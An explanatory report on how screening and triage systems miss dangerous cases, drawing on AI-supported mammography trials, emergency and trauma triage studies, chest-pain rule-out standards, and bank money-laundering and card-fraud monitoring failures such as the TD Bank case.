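The Swedish MASAI trial tested using AI scores to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI-supported group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

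Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this cut the number of readings by 44%. Detection rose by 29%, from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. The final results, from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, came out in January 2026, after two years of follow-up:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
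|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would lead to more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This is good evidence that halving the number of readers for most mammograms did not cause many more misses, but it does not establish that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers.

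The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because it comes from the detection method. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Doctors may have caught some of them usefully early, and others may never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. If that is right, later screening rounds should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

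In a Spanish trial led by Elías-Cabot and published in March 2026, AI cleared low-risk mammograms on its own, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. All 31,301 women also had standard double reading, so the researchers could compare both methods on the same mammograms. The AI method cut radiologists' work by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. It also increased recalls for further tests by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's preset limit.

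The higher detection rate is a net figure, so AI support may have helped radiologists find enough extra cancers in the images they still read to outweigh any that the AI cleared. The standard reading would reveal cancers that the AI cleared and radiologists recognised, but not those that both passed as normal. Finding those requires counting interval cancers, which was not among the trial's primary outcomes.

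Radiologists and AI probably miss some of the same cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* measured how often an AI system gave its highest score to mammograms from women with cancer. For cancers found by screening, the rate rose from 87.1% with the older version to 93.5% with the newer one. For interval cancers, it was 45.0% with the older version and 44.5% with the newer. The upgrade made the system better at recognising cancers that radiologists already found, but not those they had missed, some of which were probably impossible to see.

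### When repeat screening recovers misses

Repeat screening can find a cancer that an earlier round missed. If a test finds two-thirds of cancers each time and its errors are independent between rounds, two rounds will find about 89% of the cancers present at both.

*Faecal immunochemical tests (FIT) versus colonoscopy for surveillance after screening and polypectomy* studied people being monitored after polyp removal. The participants took a stool test every year for three years, and 29 of them had cancer.

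| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One test, threshold 40 | 27.6% | 94.1% |
| Three yearly tests, threshold 40 | 58.6% | 86.4% |
| One test, threshold 10 | 51.7% | 86.2% |
| Three yearly tests, threshold 10 | 72.4% | 71.1% |

Three tests at the higher threshold caught 17 cancers and one test at the lower threshold caught 15, with almost the same specificity. Repeating the test can therefore replace lowering the threshold, but 9 of the 17 cancers were found only in the second or third year.

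If errors had been independent, three tests at the lower threshold would have detected about 89% of cancers. They detected 72.4%, which suggests that some tumours kept giving low readings, although 29 cancers are too few to be sure. Cytology similarly tends to miss adenocarcinoma, a cancer that starts in gland cells. In the trials that Ronco and colleagues pooled, HPV-based screening cut adenocarcinomas by 69%. It cut the more common squamous-cell cancers by 22%, a reduction that could have been due to chance. For a woman with a type of abnormality that cytology tends to overlook, changing the test helps more than repeating it.

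Fast-growing tumours can cause symptoms before the next round. In the Dutch bowel programme, interval cancers were almost as common after two negative tests (9.6 per 10,000 people) as after one (10.4 per 10,000). Shorter gaps between rounds would catch more of these tumours, but would also mean more tests and more false alarms.

Repeat screening also depends on people coming back. In England, 67.6% of those invited for bowel screening in 2023–24 took part. The dangerous case must also still be there to find at the next round, which is usually true of a slow-growing tumour but not of a fraudulent payment that has already gone through.

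## How many serious cases does emergency triage miss?

In triage, the first stage of emergency care, a paramedic or nurse spends a few minutes judging how urgent each patient's condition is. That judgement decides where the patient goes or how long they wait. A patient with internal bleeding may have only hours, whereas a missed cancer can often wait until the next screening round.

In emergency medicine, misses are called under-triage (rating a serious case as less urgent than it is) and false alarms are called over-triage (rating a minor case as more urgent than it is).

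An under-triaged patient usually still sees a doctor. Emergency departments examine almost everyone who waits, so under-triage there mainly delays care. An ambulance crew that underestimates an injury takes the patient to an ordinary hospital, which may later arrange a transfer. A missed case is harder to correct when doctors send a patient with chest pain home.

### Targets for injured patients

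Trauma centres are hospitals with specialist teams ready to treat severe injuries. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) cites a US study in which seriously injured adults were 20% less likely to die in hospital if they went to a top-level trauma centre. The American College of Surgeons therefore aims to limit under-triage to at most 5% of seriously injured patients, but tolerates over-triage of up to 35%.

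The two limits are even further apart when counted in patients, because serious injuries are rare. Among 1,000 injured people, of whom 31 have major trauma, the limits would allow one or two misses and about 339 false alarms.

A research review that Newgard and colleagues cite found under-triage of 14% to 34% and over-triage of 12% to 31%. Ambulance services stay within the limit for false alarms but far exceed the limit for misses.

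Emergency triage misses serious cases partly because the signs available at the roadside are weak. Most items on the US checklist are specific but not sensitive. Any single item is enough to escalate a patient, so the list as a whole is more sensitive than its individual items, but it still misses too many serious cases.

Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, tested 22 checklists and scores on the records of 2,607 patients from four English regions. Major trauma meant an injury that would benefit from rapid care at a trauma centre, and 3.1% of injured patients had one. None of the 22 tools came near 95% sensitivity. The table applies the results for five of them to 1,000 injured people:

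| Tool | Major trauma found, of 31 | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma Score | 3 | 28 | 8 |
| MATTS specific | 12 | 19 | 47 |
| US checklist, 2011 version | 13 | 18 | 119 |
| MATTS balanced | 18 | 13 | 126 |
| MATTS sensitive | 22 | 9 | 235 |

Fuller and colleagues favour the MATTS specific tool, which misses 19 of the 31. They cite economic studies that consistently found the surgeons' targets poor value for money, because most of the extra patients sent to trauma centres have minor injuries. Each miss counts for much more under the surgeons' targets, so the disagreement is partly about how many unnecessary journeys are acceptable to get one more seriously injured patient to a trauma centre.

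These results come from applying written criteria to ambulance records. Paramedics also use their own judgement, which generally raises sensitivity and slightly lowers specificity. Sensitivity also depends on how serious injury is defined. The US checklist identified 43% of the patients who would benefit from a trauma centre, but about 70% of those who scored at least 16 on the Injury Severity Score, a standard scale based on the injuries that doctors eventually diagnose.

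Better triage criteria can reduce missed cases, but the gain may not last. In *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026) followed 281,268 injured patients in Ontario from 2009 to 2020. Of the 37,174 with severe injuries, 63.5% first went to a hospital that was not a trauma centre. When new criteria took full effect in 2015, the under-triage rate fell by a relative 15.2%, without a matching rise in over-triage. It then rose by 2.4% a year, which would cancel the improvement in about seven years.

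Tillmann and colleagues suspect that paramedics returned to old habits as time passed after their training, but they had no ambulance notes to check this. They recommend regular feedback. Their figures also include people who made their own way to hospital and people who lived too far from a trauma centre for any checklist to help.

### How the denominator changes the miss rate

A trauma system can appear to meet the 5% target while missing half of its severely injured patients. In Sweden, *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation* compared old and new criteria for calling out a hospital's full trauma team. It calculated under-triage in two ways:

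| | Old criteria | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Severely injured patients | 93 | 79 |
| Severely injured patients who did not get the full team | 50 | 39 |
| Misses as a share of severely injured patients | 53.8% | 49.4% |
| Misses as a share of all patients who did not get the full team | 4.8% | 7.1% |

The last row is 100% minus the negative predictive value, so it is low mainly because serious injuries are rare. It rises under the new criteria although the share of severely injured patients missed falls, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

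Larger datasets have a similar problem with definitions. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit* calculated under-triage in the Swedish and Norwegian trauma registries using several accepted definitions, and the results ranged from 15.5% to 58.1%. Comparing under-triage between two trauma systems therefore means little unless both use the same definition.

### Why triage misses older patients

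Ambulance crews miss serious injuries most often in older people. Alshibani, Alharbi and Conroy (2021), in *Under-triage of older trauma patients in prehospital care*, reviewed 23 studies, nearly all from the United States. In one, under-triage was 50% for older patients and 18% for younger ones. In another, the triage criteria missed 5% of serious gunshot injuries but 94.3% of serious injuries from falls.

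A fall from standing height looks harmless but can severely injure a frail person. Older people's bodies also respond differently to injury, and existing illnesses and regular medicines can hide the warning signs. Flint (2025), in *Geriatric trauma triage failure*, summarises a German study that found 58% under-triage among patients over 70. A consistent cause was crews not treating a systolic blood pressure below 110 as a warning sign. The general US criteria for adults in 2011 used a threshold of 90, but an older person in danger may never have a pressure that low.

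Special criteria for older people catch more injuries at a high price. *Evaluation of elderly specific pre-hospital trauma triage criteria* reports what happened in one study as researchers added criteria one after another:

| Criteria | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adult criteria | 39.9% | 89.9% |
| Plus vital-sign limits for older people | 74.4% | 47.5% |
| Plus two or more existing illnesses | 91.3% | 16.9% |
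| Plus use of blood-thinning medicine | 95.6% | 14.0% |

Only the last version reaches 95% sensitivity, but it would escalate 86% of the older people who had no serious injury, so the first stage would hardly sort patients at all.

Crews also overrule or overlook the criteria. In another US study in the review by Alshibani and colleagues, 583 older patients met the criteria for a higher-level trauma centre, but crews took only 222 (38.1%) to one. A more sensitive checklist would not have changed where the other 361 went, because they already met the existing criteria.

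The harm this does to older people is less certain than the harm to younger adults. Newgard and colleagues note that some studies found lower mortality among older people in trauma centres and others found no effect. According to *The Norwegian national trauma registry*, 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients in 2023 did not have a trauma team waiting, and 38 of the 254 died. Of those 38, 36 were over 64. The registry cannot show how many a trauma team would have saved.

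### Five million emergency visits

More than 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) as their triage scale. A nurse gives each patient a level from I (most urgent) to V (least urgent). In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (2023), Sax, Warton and colleagues graded these decisions for 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Californian hospitals between 2016 and 2020.

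They compared each nurse's decision with the care that the patient went on to receive. Their definitions rest on two things: critical treatments, such as a breathing tube or a transfusion, and resources, meaning types of care such as blood tests, scans and intravenous fluids. In simplified form, the rules are:

| Nurse's level | Under-triage if the patient | Over-triage if the patient |
|---|---|---|
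| I | – | used fewer than two types of resource and had no critical treatment |
| II | needed life-saving treatment within an hour | used fewer than two types of resource |
| III | needed critical treatment at any time | used fewer than two types of resource |
| IV | used more than one type of resource or needed critical treatment or admission | used no resources |
| V | used any resource or needed admission | – |

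By these rules, the nurses got 32.2% of visits wrong, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%. Many of the under-triage cases were minor, such as a patient at level IV who needed two types of test instead of one. Sax and colleagues counted 57,794 cases of what they call meaningful under-triage, about 1.1% of all visits.

The figures look much worse as a share of patients in danger. Nurses put about 18% of all visits in the top two levels, and these visits included 65.9% of the patients who needed critical treatment. The other third went into levels III to V, including stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs and patients with septic shock. Of those who needed life-saving treatment within an hour, 14.1% were in levels III to V and another 46.8% were in level II instead of level I.

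After adjustment for other differences, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than White patients. The risk was 37% higher for people who had recently been in intensive care and 30% higher for people taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug. Many level III misses involved dangerously low blood sugar, and Sax and colleagues suggest that an automatic alert about diabetes drugs could help nurses. Unlike in trauma, the oldest patients had the lowest risk, and people aged 80 or over were 34% less likely to be under-triaged than those aged 18 to 29.

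The grading uses hindsight, so a patient who was stable at triage and collapsed an hour later counts as a miss, even if no nurse could have foreseen it. Sax and colleagues also studied version 4 of the index, and version 5, which has more guidance on recognising critical illness, came out in 2023.

In a follow-up study, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) examined 5,929 patients with one of three emergencies to measure the delays that under-triage causes. Under-triaged patients with an aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, waited 8.9 minutes longer for a doctor to order a scan and stayed 64 minutes longer in the department before transfer or admission. For under-triaged patients with bleeding around the brain, doctors ordered the scan only 2.4 minutes later, which may make no medical difference,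 but ordered blood-pressure medicine 33.3 minutes later. Under-triage made almost no difference for patients with the third emergency, a major type of heart attack.

A second check protected the heart attack patients. Nurses at all 21 hospitals follow a protocol for recording a rapid electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, when they suspect a heart attack. About 16% of the heart attack patients had a middling triage level, but doctors ordered the ECG within five minutes for the typical patient, whatever the triage level.

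### AI-assisted triage

Software could help triage nurses by combining symptoms, vital signs and medical history. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomly assigned 18,000 adults at a busy emergency department to AI-supported triage, the ESI or the Manchester Triage System, another widely used scale. The AI group had 61% lower odds of dying in the department than the Manchester group, and its complication rate was 4.42%, compared with 10.25% in the Manchester group.

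This is a very large effect for a change in how staff sort patients, since the treatments stayed the same. The trial had one author and took place in one department, so other hospitals need to repeat it before anyone relies on the size of the benefit. There is little other evidence on patient outcomes. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* found only six studies to review, the smallest with 146 patients.

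Studies of AI triage in primary care have measured misses more directly. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. The study with the 2% rate used a stricter definition, which may explain the low figure. No study attributed serious harm to the software, but the under-triage rates come from samples of fewer than 900 cases, which may be too small to include a rare, life-threatening miss.

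### Chest pain and the acceptable miss rate

Chest pain brings more than 7 million people a year to US emergency departments. Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci (2019), in *Time to Move On*, note that as few as 10% of them have acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and other sudden losses of blood flow to the heart. A blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, helps doctors send the others home quickly.

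A rapid rule-out for heart attacks starts from the highest rate of heart attack, cardiac death or similar events that doctors will accept among the patients they send home. Researchers measure troponin in a large group of patients on arrival and follow them for about 30 days. They look for the highest troponin level below which the event rate stays within that limit. In practice, doctors combine the troponin result with an ECG and often a second troponin test.

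In an international survey published in 2013, Than and colleagues asked emergency physicians what miss rate they would accept. Most would accept a rate below 1%. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* and other later papers use this standard. *The conundrum* also reports that Dutch family doctors aimed to miss between 0.1% and 1.0% of cases. A study of 298 Dutch patients, which included out-of-hours clinics, found an actual miss rate of 8.2%.

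A triage rule can keep cardiac events to 1% of discharged patients and still miss a large share of cardiac cases. Suppose doctors use the rule to send home 600 of 1,000 patients, and 6 of those 600 (1%) have a cardiac event. The rule missed 6% of cases if 100 of the 1,000 patients were going to have an event, but 30% if only 20 were.

Whether a hospital meets the 1% limit also depends on what counts as an event. *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* followed 926 patients whom doctors had sent home on their usual judgement. The event rate was 2.2% when it included every later heart procedure and every significant narrowing of an artery, but 0.5% when it included only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures to restore blood flow.

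The basic HEART score, a popular points system based on history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin, also falls short of the standard. According to *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)*, a review of more than 11,000 patients found events in 1.6% of those with low scores. Versions that repeat the troponin test have much lower event rates.

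Critics of a very low limit argue that extra testing also harms patients. Scans can give false alarms, which can lead to invasive heart examinations that occasionally cause bleeding or a stroke. The lower the risk among cleared patients, the more of them must face these dangers for each event that testing might prevent.

*Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management* reports on 12,853 visits that ended in discharge after a short observation. Within 30 days, 25 of them (0.20%) were followed by acute coronary syndrome or a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Keeping every patient in for more tests would have meant about 514 extra work-ups for each event, even if the tests had prevented all 25. The tests would probably have prevented fewer, because seven of the patients returned 3 to 29 days later with new ECG changes that suggest their disease had progressed since the first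 visit.

### Safety nets for patients triaged too low

Some seriously injured patients whom triage misses reach the right hospital later, by transfer. In the US study of older patients (the one with 583 flagged cases), crews took 206 seriously injured people to hospitals that were not higher-level trauma centres. Those hospitals later transferred 51 of them (24.8%) to higher-level centres.

Emergency departments rely mainly on reassessment to catch serious cases that triage missed. Nurses can repeat a waiting patient's vital signs and move the patient up the queue if the readings worsen. Hospitals often formalise this with an early warning score, in which staff add points for abnormal readings and call a doctor if the total exceeds a set threshold.

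There is little evidence that such systems help. Considine, Fry and colleagues (2021), in *Systems for recognition and response to deteriorating emergency department patients*, found 33 studies, all observational, covering 109,066 patients. Fourteen measured the score only on arrival, which cannot detect a later decline. Only two compared care with and without a system. One found no significant change in deaths, intensive care use or length of stay. In the other, as a hospital introduced alert criteria and new charts, staff failed to report the decline of 54.0% of deteriorating patients, down from 86.7%. With 150 patients at each stage, that fall could have been due to chance.

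Reassessment also has errors. In one of the studies, staff added up 20.6% of the scores incorrectly, and about four in five of the wrong totals were too low. But staff also called for help for 40% of the patients whose scores never reached the alert level, presumably because something else worried them.

Patients who go home are advised to come back if symptoms return or get worse, so that missed cases can still be caught. In the study of 12,853 discharges, 2.16% of visits led to a return with chest pain within 72 hours. Return visits over 30 days revealed three blood clots in the lungs and one aortic dissection. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the advice brought anyone back sooner. The advice can help only if patients have time to act on a warning, and four of the 25 cardiac events were cardiac arrests outside hospital.

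## What do fraud and money-laundering checks leave unexamined?

When a bank's first check misses card fraud, the cardholder often notices the payment, much as an emergency patient whose condition was underrated at triage can come back if they get worse. Money laundering, which disguises the proceeds of crime as ordinary income, rarely has a victim who sees the transaction and complains. If the first check clears a laundered payment, the bank may never find out, or may find out only when the police call.

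### From transaction to report

The first stage in a bank is software that applies rules or a statistical model to transactions. Deep review is an investigation by an analyst. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024), a charging document, describes the usual steps in anti-money-laundering work:

1. The software runs transactions through a set of rules, which banks call scenarios.
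2. A transaction or group of transactions that meets a scenario's conditions generates an alert.
3. An analyst reviews the alert and decides whether the activity is suspicious.
4. If it is, the analyst escalates it for further investigation, or the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the financial crimes bureau of the US Treasury.

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) sets out the legal duties behind these steps. A bank must report suspicious transactions that add up to at least $5,000, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts. It must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not.

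Card fraud checks have to work faster. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system modelled on one in daily use at a payments company. The payment terminal checks the PIN and balance, and a few simple rules block obvious frauds, all within milliseconds. Every payment that passes goes through before more elaborate rules and a trained model compare it with the cardholder's habits and give it a fraud score. Investigators phone the holders of the cards with the most suspicious payments and block any card a thief has used. By then the first fraudulent payment has gone through, so the investigation mainly prevents later ones.

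### Why thresholds follow staffing

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues model the daily alerts as the k riskiest transactions, where k is the number that investigators have time to check. The threshold is therefore the score of the kth riskiest transaction. If investigators can check 100 cards a day, a good model can find nearly all the cards thieves use when there are 50 of them, but even a perfect model finds only half when there are 200.

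The paper recommends comparing systems on past data with a measure that doesn't show this loss. The measure is the number of frauds found divided by the largest number that investigators could have found. On the day with 200 stolen cards, when investigators could have found at most 100, a system that found 100 would score 100%.

Money-laundering thresholds often depend on staffing too, although less openly. From 2009 to 2014, U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, limited its alerts to the number its staff could handle, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. The bank concealed this from its main regulator. In 2018 its parent company accepted a $528 million penalty.

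Banks have reason to limit alerts, since an alert is useful only if someone reviews it. TD Bank, the tenth largest US bank, had more than 70,000 unreviewed alerts in 2018. But a bank that sets its alert threshold according to staffing has to raise it whenever transactions grow faster than the number of analysts. It then clears cases that it would have investigated a year earlier, although they are no less dangerous.

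FinCEN found that TD Bank's managers approved only changes to its list of high-risk countries that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". Staff could therefore remove countries from monitoring but not add any. For the monitoring scenarios that covered cash machines, adding every country the bank itself considered high-risk would have raised monthly alerts by more than 250%.

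### What TD Bank never monitored

TD Bank's largest gap was in the types of transaction it checked, not the thresholds it set. After about 2011, its software did not examine domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries most US salary payments and automatic bill payments. It also left out most cheques, transfers between accounts at the bank and many other types of transaction.

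The Department of Justice calculated the effect for the period from January 2018 to April 2024:

| | Never monitored | Share of the bank's total |
|---|---|---|
| Number of transactions | over 14.6 billion | 92% |
| Value of transactions | over $18.3 trillion | 74% |

These figures imply that the average unmonitored transaction was worth about $1,250 and the average monitored one about $5,000. The bank was concentrating on larger sums, but prosecutors found that it had not systematically reviewed its exclusions since 2008. In 2012, employees proposed monitoring domestic ACH transfers, and an executive rejected the idea. Another employee pointed out the gap in 2019 and 2020, also without success.

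The bank's annual coverage reviews after 2017 obscured the problem by recording ACH payments as monitored, although the software examined only the small international part. Nobody tested which transactions were reaching the software. In 2023, staff compared it with its planned replacement, and one presentation put the difference at $220 billion of transactions a month. The bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the work, but took no steps to reduce the risk until a regulator found out.

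Nobody knows how much of the $18.3 trillion was criminal, since it included low-risk payments as well as high-risk ones. One example of the harm is a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Between 2018 and 2023, the bank processed more than 3,000 transactions for the scheme, worth over $300 million. Nearly half involved cheques, which the bank was not properly monitoring. It began reporting the scheme only after law enforcement asked about it in 2021, and those first reports covered about 1% of the suspicious activity.

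An exclusion of this kind adds another factor to the product rule for two-stage systems:

system sensitivity = share of dangerous cases that enter the system × first-stage sensitivity × sensitivity of deep review on the dangerous cases that reach it

If suspicious activity at TD Bank had been spread across transactions in proportion to their value, only 26 of every 100 suspicious cases would have entered the monitoring system. A first stage with 90% sensitivity, followed by a perfect deep review, would have caught about 23 of them. Tests on monitored transactions would still have shown 90% sensitivity, because the other 74 cases would have appeared in neither the alerts nor the cleared cases. Lowering every threshold until the software flagged all monitored transactions would have raised the number caught only to 26.

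TD Bank made a different mistake with Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, and better thresholds could have corrected it. In 2020 the bank added Zelle payments to two scenarios designed for wire transfers, which tend to be much larger. The scenarios flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days, but personal Zelle activity could not exceed $10,000 in any 30 days. A customer could trigger an alert only by using nearly the whole 30-day limit in five days. The bank's customers moved over $75 billion through Zelle, almost entirely unmonitored, while managers told a regulator that scenarios covered it.

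In 2011, the bank had also switched off several scenarios for large cash transactions by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, and it left them off until late 2022. Two of the three money-laundering networks in the case moved hundreds of millions of dollars in cash during that time without setting off those alerts.

In October 2024 TD Bank and its US parent pleaded guilty. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) puts the three networks' total at more than $670 million. The ABA Banking Journal (2024) lists the main penalties as a $1.43 billion criminal fine, a $452 million forfeiture, a $1.3 billion civil penalty from FinCEN and five years' probation. The bank also agreed to limit its US banking assets to $434 billion, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024). The bank admitted only the facts in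 its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.

FinCEN also required a look-back, in which an independent consultant reviews old transactions for activity that the bank should have reported. A look-back can find missed cases in an excluded category because the transaction records still exist, although it cannot recover the money.

### Testing below the line

In below-the-line testing, a bank samples transactions that fell just short of an alert threshold and has analysts investigate them as if they had triggered alerts. If many are reportable, the threshold is too high.

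Suppose a scenario flags customers who send more than $8,000 abroad in a week. Each month it produces 600 alerts, and analysts find 60 that the bank should report. The bank then investigates a random tenth of the cases between $6,000 and $8,000:

| Amount sent in a week | Cases per month | Investigated | Reportable cases found | Estimated reportable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $8,000 | 600 | 600 | 60 | 60 |
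| $6,000 to $8,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 6 | 60 |
| Under $6,000 | 50,000 | 0 | – | unknown |

The sample suggests that the scenario misses as many cases just below the threshold as it catches above it. This estimate rests on only six cases, so the true figure for the middle band could plausibly be from about 20 to 130. Lowering the threshold to $6,000 would add 2,000 alerts a month, and one in 33 of them would lead to a reportable case, compared with one in 10 alerts now. The bank would have to decide whether finding those cases is worth the extra analysts.

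The test covers only a narrow band. If just 0.2% of the cases under $6,000 were reportable, there would be another 100 misses, and the scenario's sensitivity would be 27% instead of the 50% calculated from the first two rows. The test also cannot find misses in a type of payment that the software never examines, because those payments have no score to compare with a threshold.

U.S. Bank ran these tests and found that it should have reported between 25% and 80% of the transactions in its samples. Compliance staff repeatedly asked for lower thresholds and more resources, but the bank stopped the testing instead. When it later reanalysed six months of transactions without the old practices, it generated 24,179 extra alerts and filed 2,121 suspicious activity reports that it had missed, or one report for every 11 alerts. This yield was lower than in the samples, perhaps because the reanalysis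 included transactions further below the old limits.

TD Bank's managers knew about this case. A senior compliance executive told an internal committee that the other bank had "ignored or discontinued" examining transactions below each threshold, and that TD Bank did examine them. By then TD Bank had effectively stopped too. From 2018 to 2022, it tested the threshold of only one of its roughly 40 US scenarios.

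Supervisors expect banks to justify their thresholds with tests. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, in its guidance *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, calls for testing before and after a system goes live, and for written records of the scenarios, their assumptions and their thresholds. Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, lists threshold setting, tuning and periodic review among the key processes in its *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024). US prosecutors cited the abandoned tests in both cases as part of the banks' failures.

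### How missed card fraud distorts the next model

Card fraud systems learn from past transactions, each labeled fraudulent or genuine. The labels come from three sources and arrive at different speeds.

Investigators provide the first labels, usually within days, but only for the cards they check. Cardholders provide others when they dispute a payment, which may take weeks. All other transactions are eventually labelled "genuine" by default because nobody has complained. In the system Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, this happens after a set period such as a month. A fraud that both the software and the cardholder miss therefore enters the training data as a genuine payment.

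*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long it took to block compromised cards in a working system. Its operators had blocked only 1% within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. This delay gives thieves time to spend more, and over 90% of the accounts had at least one further transaction within a day.

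A delay in labels is enough to make a performance estimate out of date. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this from selection bias, which arises when the model's decisions, or the true answers, affect which labels arrive. Card fraud systems have both problems. Their fastest labels come from the transactions that the current model flags as suspicious.

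Suppose thieves make 100 fraudulent payments, 60 of them large purchases abroad and 40 of them small charges close to home. The model flags 50 of the large purchases and only 4 of the small charges, and cardholders later report some of the rest:

| | Large purchases | Small charges |
|---|---|---|
| All frauds | 60 | 40 |
| Flagged and confirmed by investigators | 50 | 4 |
| Missed, then reported by cardholders | 8 | 18 |
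| Missed and later labelled genuine | 2 | 18 |

Small charges make up 40% of the fraud but only 4 of the 54 frauds that investigators confirm. Retraining a model on those labels would do little to teach it to detect small frauds. Waiting for cardholders' reports helps, but 18 of the 40 small frauds are still mislabeled. A model trained on this data may learn to clear small charges, and its misses will affect the next round of training.

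Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by training one model on investigators' labels and another on the older, delayed labels, then averaging their scores. In tests on more than 75 million online transactions, this worked better than pooling all the labels, because the many old labels no longer outweighed the few recent ones. A standard statistical correction, which gives more weight to the checked cases that most resemble ordinary transactions, did not work well on the investigators' labels. Neither method can add labels for frauds that nobody identified.

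A bank could learn about other kinds of fraud by asking investigators to check some low-scoring transactions. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered this unrealistic, because every such check takes time from a more suspicious case and investigators would ignore the requests.

### Random audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, uses a computer score to help choose which income tax returns to audit. Those audits find a lot of unpaid tax, but the IRS learns little from them about evasion on returns with low scores. It therefore also audits a random sample of returns, including many that the score would have cleared, through its National Research Program.

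The random audits recover less money per case on average, because most of the taxpayers have done little wrong. But the audits let the IRS estimate how much tax people underpay across the whole population, find types of evasion that the score misses and update the scoring formula. Although random selection removes the bias in which returns auditors examine, they still miss some income on those returns, especially cash income that leaves no records, so the IRS adjusts its estimates upwards.

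Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a similar check for fraud systems that approve low-scoring transactions and block high-scoring ones without human review. The bank sends a random share of these automatic decisions to analysts. The software decides alone only in score ranges where these audits show, with a margin for error, that mistakes are rare enough, and analysts review all other transactions.

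Deng simulated the method on three sets of financial-crime data, assuming that fraud patterns did not change over time. The software could decide 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases alone. Analysts reviewed 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1% of cases, including audits. These figures imply that the audits alone took up 8.5%, 13.4% and 24.4% of cases, which is a substantial amount of work to find out how often the software is wrong. If the bank audits fewer cases, it must wait longer for enough evidence to let the software act.

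Deng also proves that past audits cannot guarantee that present decisions are safe unless the bank assumes some limit on how fast fraud changes. The transactions that the software approves today do not have labels yet, so the bank's records so far would look the same whether those transactions were all honest or all fraudulent.

### When offenders know the threshold

Unlike tumours, offenders can change their behaviour to stay below a threshold. The best-known example is structuring, which means splitting a sum into smaller payments to avoid a reporting limit. Someone with $45,000 in cash can make five deposits of $9,000, each below the $10,000 limit above which US banks must file a report.

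Lowering the limit to $8,000 would not solve the problem, because the same person could make six deposits of $7,500. US rules instead require banks to add up related cash transactions and to report activity that seems designed to avoid the limit. Structuring deposits to avoid the limit is also a crime, even if the money is legal. Offenders can still spread deposits across several accounts or people, and the bank must then recognise that the deposits are related.

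FinCEN has warned banks about funnel accounts since 2014. Several people deposit cash into an account in one area, often in amounts below the reporting limit, and someone else soon withdraws it in another. At TD Bank, a laundering network deposited money in the United States and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. The network moved about $39 million with help from five bank employees.

Banks keep many of their other thresholds secret to make them harder to avoid, but offenders can still learn by trial and error. Da Ying Sze, who ran the largest of the three networks, tried to launder money through many financial institutions and found TD Bank's policies by far the most permissive. He put about $474 million of his scheme's $653 million through TD Bank.

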